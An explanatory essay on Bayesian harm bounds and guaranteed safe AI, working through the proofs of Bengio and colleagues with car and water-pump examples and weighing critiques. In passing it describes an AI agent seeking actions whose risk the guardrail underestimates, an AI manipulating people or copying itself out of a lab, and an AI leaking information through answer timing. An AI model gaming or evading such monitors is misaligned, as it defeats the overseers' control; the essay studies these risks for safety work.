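# Whether Conditional Probabilistic Safety Guarantees Have Value in an Open-Ended World

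## What a conditional probabilistic guarantee is

A conditional probabilistic guarantee, or conditional guarantee for short, is a proved statement that some risk stays below a given number if a list of assumptions holds. Engineers and statisticians routinely rely on such statements. Several AI safety researchers want to build advanced AI systems around them. Before the system acts, a calculation would set an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if that bound were low enough. People disagree about how much such a bound is worth in a world where things keep happening that nobody thought of.

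*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) imagines a self-driving car that drives a million test miles without the test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, as long as people use it in the same operating domain, meaning the same sort of roads, weather and traffic. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still pass this test about 37 percent of the time, and it takes roughly three million miles without a failure to rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence. More test driving reduces this uncertainty, but the figure still depends on the operating domain staying the same. The paper points out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. If they do, the test no longer justifies the figure, however many miles it covered, though this doesn't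 mean the car has become dangerous.

### Theories and their weights

The guarantees under dispute come largely from Bayesian statistics, which starts from a set of rival theories. A theory here assigns a probability to everything that might happen next, including harm, given a situation and an action. A world model is one theory or a weighted collection of theories. A theory's weight before the data come in is its prior. To take the data into account, the system multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory gave to the actual observations, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These new weights are the posterior.

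Suppose the makers of the car consider three theories and want to know how risky a particular merge into dense traffic is. (The numbers are invented.)

| Theory | Prior | Chance of a clean million-mile test | Posterior | Chance that this merge ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: other drivers go on as they did during the test | 0.90 | nearly 1 | 0.909 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bolder: other drivers cut in more once they know the car always brakes | 0.09 | nearly 1 | 0.091 | 1 in 100 |
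| Faulty: the sensors misread dense traffic, causing a failure every 100,000 miles | 0.01 | 1 in 22,000 | under 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 |

The clean test nearly rules out Faulty. It does not change the odds between Steady and Bolder, because a clean record was nearly certain under both. More testing of the same kind would not change those odds either, so the ten-to-one ratio between the two comes entirely from the prior.

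The makers can now estimate the risk of the merge in two ways. They can average over the theories by posterior weight, which gives about 1 in 1,100. Or they can discard theories with negligible posterior weight and take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts, which is 1 in 100. The remaining theories form the cautious set, and that highest probability is the cautious bound. The choice can change the result of a guardrail, a check that runs while the system is operating and rejects any action or output whose estimated risk is too high. With a threshold of 1 in 500, a guardrail that uses the average allows the merge, but one that uses the cautious bound rejects it.

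*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) motivates the cautious choice with a committee of wise people. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A vote might go against that member, but if the committee adopts the highest probability of harm that any member forecasts, the true probability cannot be higher. Some members' theories are more plausible than others, so the paper weights them by their posterior probabilities and proves, under stated conditions, that the cautious bound is above the true risk with high probability.

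The committee story assumes that somebody at the table is right. This assumption, called realizability, is that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior weight above zero. When no theory considered is true, there is misspecification. Suppose someone starts selling a cheap transmitter that makes autonomous cars detect obstacles that aren't there. None of the three theories includes such a device. The real chance of a crash in that merge might now be 1 in 5, but the calculation would still give 1 in 100.

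*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of proved bounds for systems that learn by trial and reward, warns that when the assumptions behind many of these bounds fail, the bounds become vacuous and the algorithms may produce bad policies "without warning". The word "vacuous" is more useful if it describes only bounds that are true but uninformative, such as "the probability of harm is at most 1". Readers can see that such a bound is useless, but they can't tell from a bound of 1 in 100 whether the assumption behind it is true.

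Some misspecifications do less damage than the one in the transmitter example. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) first assumes that the true function lies in the class the learner searches, then allows the best function in the class to differ from the truth by up to some amount κ. The guarantee still holds if κ is no larger than the accuracy the learner is aiming for. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), which concerns controllers that learn while staying out of forbidden states, a wrong model still preserves safety if its worst-case forecast is at least as pessimistic as the truth. The transmitter meets neither condition, because the error is large and makes the model too optimistic.

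### Four conditions

A Bayesian safety bound can depend on four separate conditions. Realizability gets most of the attention, but a good argument about one condition may not apply to the others.

Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume in their 2024 paper that the true theory is among the hypotheses, as the guarantee requires. This theory must get everything relevant right at once. They leave open whether bounds could instead work with partial explanations, such as the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong without describing the whole universe.

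The true theory also needs enough prior weight. A weight just above zero satisfies realizability, but the theory may still drop out of the cautious set, which has the same effect as leaving it out from the start. The 2024 paper therefore requires the cut-off for staying in the set, expressed as a share of posterior weight, to be smaller than the true theory's prior weight multiplied by the chance of failure that the user tolerates. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the user tolerates a 5 percent chance that the bound fails, the cut-off must be below 1 in 20,000. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can look up its prior weight. That weight may also be smaller than 1 in 1,000. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) favour a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory, so ten extra bits of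 description divide its weight by 1,024. A low weight can make a weaker bound in the 2024 paper vacuous. That bound divides by the same product of prior weight and tolerated failure, which with the numbers above means multiplying by 20,000, so the ceiling can easily exceed 1.

The guarantee also requires computing the posterior, or approximating it closely enough. Adding up the predictions of every theory is infeasible for any interesting set of theories, so the proposals train neural networks to approximate the answer. Bengio stresses in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the approximation can converge on the true posterior with more computing power, without needing ever more data. This is an advantage, but it helps only with this condition. Even a perfectly computed posterior over the three theories about the car would still leave out the transmitter.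 Finite networks also make errors, and those errors need not be random. An AI agent whose actions have to pass the guardrail might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

Lastly, "harm" has to be correctly defined. The 2024 paper treats harm as a yes-or-no variable and leaves the process that would generate data about it to future work. Even when the definition is clear, the recorded data may not match it. For example, a car company that counts crashes by airbag deployments could miss a cyclist knocked over at low speed. Under one theory the variable means "harm occurred", and under another it means "the log shows harm". As long as the log works properly, the two theories agree on every observation, so the data give no reason to prefer the first. Once the log fails, the second fits the data better, even though it is wrong. Harm is harder to define outside traffic. Dalrymple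 and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

### What "open-ended" means

A world is open-ended, in the sense used here, if new kinds of events, actors and actions appear in it that nobody listed in advance. The road with the transmitter is open-ended because it has a new device on it, a new sort of person with an interest in making cars brake, and a new thing that such a person can do. Unfamiliar situations alone don't make a world open-ended. The board game Go has nine rules, which fit on a page of code, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 paper. Players constantly reach positions that no one has seen before, but Go isn't open-ended, because the rules cover every one of those positions.

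Dalrymple and colleagues expect that using powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, and they advise everyone to assume that the conditions of use will drift away from the conditions of testing. Open-endedness mainly threatens two of the four conditions, the presence of the true theory and the definition of harm. It differs from misspecification, because a machine's family of theories might include some that no person ever wrote down. The 2025 paper sets no limit on the length of a theory so that the family will be rich enough, though whether it can be is disputed.

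### Two research programmes

The first of the two programmes behind the dispute is guaranteed safe AI, a name Dalrymple and colleagues introduced in May 2024 for a family of proposals that aim at quantitative safety guarantees. They were motivated partly by dissatisfaction with testing: ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative has three components. A world model describes what would happen as a result of the AI's outputs. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies either a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read, and count only levels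 8 to 10 as strong. Under their definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, exaggerate them for safety. This is hard to achieve in an open-ended world.

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio also co-authored the guaranteed safe AI paper, and he continues the work at the research organisation LawZero. Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories and weights them by their posteriors, and an inference machine, a neural network that uses the weighted theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. One intended use is as a guardrail for another AI that does act. Scientist AI would work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed output violates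 at least one of them, and reject the output if that probability is above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that this requires Scientist AI to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. In the short term they would adapt an existing language model. In the long term they plan to train the predictor from scratch towards the Bayesian posterior, which they hope will give hard safety guarantees as computing power grows without limit.

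Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The most substantive critiques she knew of were *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and an article by Andrew Dickson called *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Both critics argue that science is nowhere near the complete and accurate models such proofs would need, so a bound derived from a model does not amount to a guarantee about the world. In defence of the approach, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that other people can audit them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), takes a third position. It promises safety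 only relative to the posterior, meaning what one could reasonably anticipate from the available data, and leaves open whether the posterior reflects the real dangers.

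## How the Bayesian bound on harm is proved

The committee's cautious rule works as long as the member with the correct theory stays. But a committee that admitted every conceivable theory would forbid everything, because for any action, some theory predicts harm. Some members therefore have to leave, and the obvious choice is those whose theories fit the data worst. Data can be misleading for a while, though, so the correct member might be one of them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio and colleagues circulated in 2024 and published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, is mostly about this problem.

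A small example with invented numbers makes the proofs easier to follow. An AI agent that runs a water company's pumps proposes to raise the pressure in an old main. Harm means the main bursts. Under theory A the main is sound, under B its joints are worn, and under C it is corroded along its whole length. The company gives the three theories prior weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the agent raises the pressure, the chance of a burst is 0.001 under A, 0.02 under B and 0.10 under C. Theory C is true, but nobody knows that.

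### When the observations are independent

The paper starts with the easier case, in which every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, like repeated tosses of one coin. Suppose an inspector checks a randomly chosen stretch of the main each week, and the chance of finding a leak is 0.1 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.5 under C. Each leak multiplies the odds of C against A by five, and each clean inspection multiplies them by five ninths. Since C is true, about half the inspections find a leak, and these raise the odds more than the clean inspections lower them.

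Proposition 3.1 generalizes this. If the true theory has a positive prior weight and no two theories are the same distribution, then with probability one its posterior weight tends to 1 and every other theory's tends to 0. So from some observation onwards, the true theory always has the largest weight.

The proof relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. It states that if the true theory is drawn at random with the prior weights as probabilities, the posterior settles on that theory with probability one. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) explains that the theorem allows exceptions as long as the exceptional theories have a total prior weight of zero. If all the prior weight is on a single theory, Doob's theorem still applies, but the posterior is right only if that theory is true.

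Bengio and colleagues deal with the exceptions by considering only countably many theories, meaning theories that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A theory on such a list with positive weight cannot belong to a set whose total weight is zero, so it cannot be an exception. This step fails for a continuous family, such as one theory for every leak rate between 0 and 1 with a smooth prior over them. Each rate then has zero weight, and, as Miller concedes, for any given rate one cannot say whether the posterior would settle on it.

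Proposition 3.3 uses this to bound the probability of harm by the prediction of a single theory, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. Once the true theory permanently has the largest posterior weight, the chosen theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does. Suppose the true theory has weight p and predicts harm with probability h, and the chosen theory has weight q and predicts harm with probability k. The chosen theory has the largest product, so qk ≥ ph. The true theory has the largest weight, so pk ≥ qk. Therefore pk ≥ ph, and dividing by p gives k ≥ h. The argument doesn't depend on which action the agent proposes, so the bound starts to hold for all actions at the same time.

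The paper gives no general date for that moment, but it does give an average rate for any given rival. With each observation, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the true theory grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two theories predict the data. In the example, the odds of C against A typically grow by a factor of about 1.7 per inspection, so C makes up its initial deficit in about two weeks. If the chance of a leak under A were 0.49 instead of 0.1, this would take about 4,600 weeks, or nearly ninety years. An infinite list can contain rivals that are even closer to the true theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that stronger assumptions about the theories would give a guaranteed rate.

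The company also can't tell when the moment has passed, because it knows which theory has the highest posterior but not whether that theory is true. Before that moment, the rule can fail. With posteriors of 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, for instance, B has the largest product, and the rule gives 0.02 for an action whose true risk is 0.10.

### When the observations depend on one another

Few data sets are as simple as weekly inspections of an unchanging pipe. Pipes age, and an agent that controls the pumps influences what the inspectors find, so the second half of the paper drops the assumption that observations are independent. A theory there assigns probabilities to whole histories of observations and can therefore describe a pipe that corrodes faster after its fiftieth year or a leak caused by last month's pressure.

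With this much freedom, the posterior may never concentrate on the true theory. Two theories may disagree at first and then make identical predictions forever, in which case later data cannot distinguish them. Even so, the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall below a certain fraction of its prior probability.

To find the floor, Bengio and colleagues track W, which is one divided by the truth's posterior weight. C starts at 0.2, so W starts at 5, and it goes up whenever C loses weight. Lemma 4.1 shows that W does not rise on average if the data come from the true theory. By Bayes' rule,

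new W = old W × (mixture probability of the observation) ÷ (true probability of the observation),

where the mixture probability is the average over all theories, weighted by their current posteriors. To get the expected value of the new W, multiply each possible value by the true probability of the observation that leads to it, and add up the results. The true probability cancels. What remains is the old W times the sum of the mixture probabilities, and that sum is at most one. It is less than one if some theories leave room for observations that are impossible under the truth.

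We can check this with one inspection. The mixture probability of a leak is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the inspector finds a leak, W falls to 5 × 0.21 ÷ 0.5 = 2.1. If not, it rises to 5 × 0.79 ÷ 0.5 = 7.9. Under C both results are equally likely, so the expected value of W is the average of 2.1 and 7.9, which is 5, its starting value. C's weight rises on average, from 0.20 to about 0.30.

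A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale is unlikely to climb very high. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) states the result as a bound: the chance that the supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) presents Ville's inequality as a generalisation of Markov's inequality, which applies at a single moment. By Markov's inequality, if a non-negative quantity averages 5, the chance that it is 100 or more is at most 5 percent. By Ville's inequality, if a non-negative supermartingale starts at 5, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is also at most 5 percent.

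Bengio and colleagues explain the reason using a share whose price never rises on average. Suppose an investor buys at 5 and plans to sell as soon as the price reaches 100. If the chance of reaching 100 were greater than one in twenty, the investor would collect more than 5 on average, even if the share became worthless in every other case. But it is impossible to make an average profit on a share whose price never rises on average.

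For the water company, a W of 100 corresponds to a posterior weight of 0.01. So if C is true, its posterior weight has at least a 95 percent chance of always staying above 0.01. Proposition 4.2 is the general result that, with probability at least 1−δ, the truth's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

No better floor is possible in general. An appendix to the paper describes two theories that disagree only about the first observation, where one outcome is certain under the false theory but has probability δ under the true one. Both theories then predict fair coin tosses. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the true theory has a prior of 0.01. If that outcome occurs, the true theory's weight drops to about 0.000505, just above the floor of 0.0005, and stays there permanently because coin tosses cannot distinguish the two theories.

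The cautious set must now be defined so that the floor keeps the truth in it. With the theories ranked by posterior weight, the set contains every theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than 1, so every theory with a weight of α or more stays. If α is below δ times the truth's prior weight, the floor is higher than α, so the truth stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1−δ, which is Proposition 4.4. Proposition 4.5, the bound on harm, follows because if the truth is in the set, the highest probability of harm predicted by any member is at least the true one.

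Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) devised the set earlier, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, for a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. For each action, their program takes the lowest probability that any theory in the set gives to the demonstrator choosing it. These values usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks the demonstrator what to do. The harm bound uses the same set but takes the highest value instead of the lowest. Cohen and colleagues also note that the set has at most 1/α members, so it is finite even when the list of theories is infinite.

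δ is the chance, calculated under the true theory, that the data will at some point push that theory out of the set. It does not grow with the number of actions, so as long as the calculation is exact, the 5 percent would cover even a million actions picked specifically to get past the guardrail. But the limit on harm applies to one action at a time, and those risks add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10 percent chance of disaster, have a 93 percent chance of ending in one. A guardrail that lets through a hundred actions at 1 percent each could allow a total risk of 63 percent.

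### The example worked through

Some years of inspections and pressure readings later, the company's figures are as follows.

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Chance of a burst | Posterior × chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound pipe | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B: worn joints | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| C: corroded throughout (true) | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.0030 |

The company has had ordinary bad luck. C is true, but the readings were twelve times as probable under A as under C. By Ville's inequality, the chance that C's weight would ever fall as low as 0.03 was at most 0.03 ÷ 0.2, or 15 percent.

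If the company tolerates a δ of 0.05, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so suppose it chooses 0.009. C is last in the ranking, so it needs a weight of at least 0.009 × 1.00 to stay in the cautious set. Its weight is 0.03, so it stays, as do A and B. The cautious bound is therefore 0.10, which equals the true risk. The posterior-weighted average is the sum of the last column, 0.0053, about a nineteenth of the true risk. A guardrail that rejects everything above 0.01 would let the agent raise the pressure if it used the average, but would stop the agent if it used the cautious bound.

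Proposition 4.3 gives a weaker bound that needs no cautious set. The truth's product of weight and harm cannot exceed the largest product in the table, which is 0.0030. The true risk is the truth's product divided by its weight. Nobody knows that weight, but it is probably no lower than the floor of 0.01, so the true risk is probably no higher than 0.0030 ÷ 0.01 = 0.3. This bound is three times too high, but still low enough to be informative. In exchange, the company doesn't have to work out which theories belong to the cautious set, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

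None of these results limits how far a bound can exceed the true risk. If A had been true and the posteriors were the same, the cautious bound would still have been 0.10, a hundred times the true risk, and the company would have given up a harmless improvement. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems.

### Where each assumption enters

| Assumption | Use in the proof for independent data | Use in the proof for dependent data |
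|---|---|---|
| The truth has a positive prior weight | Rules the truth out as an exception to Doob's theorem | Makes the starting value of W finite |
| There are countably many theories | Lets every theory have a positive weight | Lets every theory have a positive weight |
| The posteriors are exact | Makes the weights settle as in Doob's theorem | Makes the true probability cancel in the average of W |
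| Harm is a yes-or-no variable | Only in the last line, where the bound becomes a probability of harm | Only in the last line, where the bound becomes a probability of harm |
| No two theories are the same | Stops a duplicate from sharing the truth's weight | None |
| Observations are independent | Needed for Doob's theorem in the form used | None |

For dependent data, the first two assumptions amount to requiring that the truth have a positive prior weight. If its prior weight is zero, W is infinite from the start and Ville's inequality gives no useful bound. Countability matters because only countably many theories can have positive weight at once.

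The cancellation in Lemma 4.1 requires exact posteriors. A neural network might estimate C's posterior at 0.005 when the exact value is 0.03, and C would then drop out of the cautious set even though its exact posterior is well above the floor. A proved limit on the error would fix this. For example, if the network's estimate for the truth were never less than a tenth of the exact value, the company could divide α by ten and keep the guarantee. But someone would have to prove such a limit for the network, and the paper leaves the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. Bengio says that the paper's simulations used toy settings, where exact calculation is possible.

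The search for the worst theory in the set is another source of error. The guardrail has to repeat it each time the agent proposes something, perhaps by drawing theories at random, favouring the more probable ones. An incomplete search can only lower the bound. If the search finds A and B but misses C, the bound is 0.02. One co-author, introducing the work of Bengio and colleagues on a forum for AI safety researchers, expected readers to object that getting the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and agreed with them. The co-author considered the ambition closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety.

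Mathematically, the assumption that harm is a yes-or-no variable is the least important of these. The lemma behind Proposition 3.3 holds for any non-negative quantity with an upper limit. The last step for dependent data doesn't need a yes-or-no variable either, because if the truth is in the set, the highest value in the set is at least the truth's value. The company could therefore bound the expected cost of repairs instead of the chance of a burst. This would often be more sensible, since a yes-or-no variable gives a burst under a field the same value as a burst under a hospital. The proof does require that the variable actually measures harm, and it may not if the records are faulty.

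### Choosing α without knowing which theory is true

With three theories, α is easy to choose. The company doesn't know which theory is true, but the smallest prior weight is 0.2, so an α below 0.01 works for all of them. An infinite list has no smallest weight, because the weights must add up to one and so get arbitrarily close to zero. Whatever α the company picks, some theories have too little prior weight for it, and if one of these is true, Proposition 4.4 does not apply. To set α correctly, the company needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. That requires a further claim about the world, for example that a computer program below a certain length describes everything relevant to the main.

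A wrong guess can lead to harm. With α at 0.05, C drops out of the set in the example and the bound falls to 0.02. With α at 0.08, B drops out as well, the bound falls to 0.001, and the guardrail lets the agent raise the pressure.

Cohen and colleagues name this as one of the two main weaknesses of their results, the other being that the true theory has to be on the list. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the truth's prior weight. That weight has to be estimated, and they have no general guidance on how to do so, since it depends entirely on the prior. The problem does not arise in their toy example, where they wrote the list of theories themselves and included the true one. A program learns to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients by imitating the employee who normally does this, and it considers about half a million theories of how she chooses.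 If these start out with equal weight, each has a weight of about 2 in a million. Cohen and colleagues set α at 10⁻¹⁴, which makes the chance that the true theory ever leaves the set less than one in 100 million. Over 20 runs, the program consulted the employee an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

They also suggest collecting data before letting the program act, then using the posterior as a new prior. The true theory will usually have gained weight by then, unless most of the theories predict much the same early data, so α can be larger. In the water company's case, however, C's weight had fallen from 0.2 to 0.03, so α would have to be even smaller, below 0.0015. The company also still would not know which new weight belongs to the true theory.

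*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) avoids the problem by using the same supermartingale argument but comparing each theory with its own prior. A theory stays as long as its posterior weight is more than δ times its prior weight. The truth then stays forever with probability at least 1−δ, and nobody has to guess its prior weight. The method works for continuous families too, with densities in place of weights. In the water example, with δ at 0.05, it keeps all three theories and also gives a bound of 0.10.

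Waudby-Smith and Ramdas apply it to an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 of them green and 350 red. After 61 draws, they can say with 95 percent confidence that most of the balls are green. The truth is certain to be on the list here, because the number of green balls must be a whole number from 0 to 1,000. They find that even a badly chosen prior does little more than make the answer less precise.

The method works less well when the list contains every theory anyone could write down. Suppose theory D is the same as A except that it says raising the pressure next Tuesday is certain to burst the main. D takes longer to describe, so its prior weight is perhaps a millionth of A's. But it has predicted every reading so far exactly as well as A, so its posterior has grown in the same proportion and it stays in the set. The cautious bound is therefore 1 next Tuesday, and it would be 1 on any other day for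 which someone had added such a theory. The rule with α avoids this by removing D because its weight is too small, but it would also remove the true theory if that had as little weight.

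## The case that such a bound is not a guarantee

Some claims for provably safe AI are unconditional. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building AI to provably meet requirements set by humans is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that he meant proof in a strong sense, with harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". In an August 2024 article, Andrew Dickson mainly attacks claims like these, but he also directs his criticism at Dalrymple and colleagues, and parts of it apply to the Bayesian bound.

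### Proofs about a model

Dickson objects that a proof works on symbols and rules, and nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the landing software would run as designed and not fail because of a bug. The guarantee did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a short circuit in the computer running the program. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

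He adds that even the right rules would be useless without data on the starting conditions. He thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body would be just as hard. When Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would need more than a million petabytes.

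Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a safety model must be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but that it doesn't have to be exact and can leave a great deal out. For example, a model can correctly put the temperature below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be. For the virus, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone, and showing this doesn't require simulating a body. The check is cautious enough that it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

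This is a good answer to the demand for complete data, but it doesn't meet the basic objection, because whether a model is sound depends on facts about the world. Dickson mentions that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Such a sequence doesn't need a protein to get it into the cell, so Ammann's check could pass it. Her model may be conservative about infection and still underestimate the risk of harm from DNA in general, and the calculation wouldn't reveal the error.

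In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed to compute which DNA sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. That is far easier to prove, and it clearly leaves the harmlessness of the listed sequences to the board's judgement. Dickson would still want to know whether the actual machine matches the one described in the proof, with no defects or hidden back doors. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but grants that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

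Dickson objects to the claim that a proof can reduce the failure rate of a complex system in the physical world to zero. He accepts formal models that give rough failure rates. Engineers calculate such rates for bridges, and he says they always regard them as estimates. Omohundro replies that every engineering discipline has precise models of its domain. But a precise model of a beam predicts only what happens under a given load, and someone still has to estimate the load.

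Ammann thinks Dickson offers a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because one can also prove that a probability is at most 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues' bound is of this kind, so the complaint about zero failure rates doesn't affect it. The point about symbols still does, because their theorem applies to the water company's actual main only if one of the listed theories is true of that main.

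### Closed domains and the argument from monitoring

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with around a million users. He says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he quite likes formal verification, but he objects that its advocates claim too much for it. In a comment under Ammann's reply, he says that when asked whether the approach is feasible, they restrict themselves to closed, well-understood domains, but when arguing that it is important, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He grants that different advocates often make these two arguments.

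*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also shows this tension. In it, Ammann says that the approach suits domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots. Yet she also wants to use it to contain AI systems that might manipulate people or copy themselves out of the laboratory. She would make the domain closed by restricting what the AI can say. If a problem provably has only one correct solution, the AI can give that solution or decline to answer, so it conveys at most one bit of information of its own choosing.

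One commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. Another read the proposal as assuming that people are safe from any message below a certain number of bits, and pointed out that nobody knows the number. The same commenter added that an AI might send information through the time or energy it takes to answer. If so, the domain isn't as closed as it seems, and the claim that engineers have closed it is another assumption that has to be defended.

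Bengio and colleagues cannot restrict the domain as easily, because their long-term goal is a guarantee "that would apply in every context". They could still offer a guardrail for one job, such as running pumps, but its success would be little evidence that the long-term goal is achievable.

Ammann wants a monitor to compare incoming data with the model while the AI is running, and to switch to a more conservative controller if they don't match. Hatfield-Dodds calls this an excellent idea, but one that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", since designers who trusted the proof would have no reason to watch for its failure.

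The reply is that a conditional claim calls for checking its condition, and the monitor does that. The water company can be certain of the proof behind its 10 percent bound and still doubt whether any of its three theories fits the pipe. If a sensor then gives readings that all three theories consider nearly impossible, the company should stop relying on the bound, even though the proof is still correct. Even if one of the theories does fit, a 10 percent chance of a burst justifies monitoring. The remark about monitoring therefore counts only against someone who claims to have guaranteed the outcome. It does show that part of the company's safety depends on the monitor, which can't help if the main bursts before the readings look odd.

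Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, thinks safety in an open world cannot be proved. He says, in a remark quoted by Ammann, that a proof would need a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from not knowing how the world works), which is impossible. A posterior measures the system's uncertainty among the theories on its list, but not the chance that the list is incomplete. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) treats safety in open worlds as a matter of control. The people in charge keep looking for anomalies and near misses and keep redesigning the system, because "design is never finished". On this view, safety comes mainly from monitoring, and a proof can at best help.

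### Whether the condition is as hard as the problem

According to the circularity objection, one must already have solved the safety problem to show that the bound's condition holds. The fullest statement of this objection is *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned, undated forum note about Bengio and colleagues' bound. The forum automatically rejected the note under a rule against text written or edited with a language model, so the note has no authority beyond its argument, which goes roughly as follows.

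1. The bound limits the real risk only if realizability holds.
2. Anyone who relies on the bound therefore has to establish that this is so.
3. For a system used across open-ended domains, establishing it means verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm could arise.
4. Verifying this is the safety problem that the bound was meant to solve.

Therefore, nobody can establish the condition without first solving the safety problem.

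Premise 1 restates what the theorem assumes. Premise 2 is reasonable as long as "establish" doesn't mean "establish with certainty", since nobody meets that standard for any claim about the world. The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which is too strong as stated, because one can know that a list contains the truth without knowing which entry is true. In the urn example from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the list is certain to be complete, but one still needs a theorem to draw a conclusion about the majority from a sample of draws. Likewise, if the water company somehow knew that its three theories covered every possible condition of the main, it would still need to calculate the risk of raising the pressure.

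A weaker version of the objection still holds. The list for the urn is complete because somebody counted the balls, but nobody can count the things that can burst a water main in the same way. A contractor might dig in the wrong place, or an intruder might feed false readings to the pumps. To vouch for a handwritten list, an expert must have thought of every such cause, and the theorem doesn't help with that. Hatfield-Dodds says much the same about guaranteed safe AI in general: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The objection has less force if nobody writes the list by hand, for instance if it contains every computer program up to some length. Then no expert has to think of each hazard, but someone still has to argue that one of those programs describes the world well enough.

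Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked on threat modelling directly, by asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. This is a good way to list threats, but it doesn't make the bound redundant. A company that has listed every threat it can think of still needs probabilities to decide whether to raise the pressure today.

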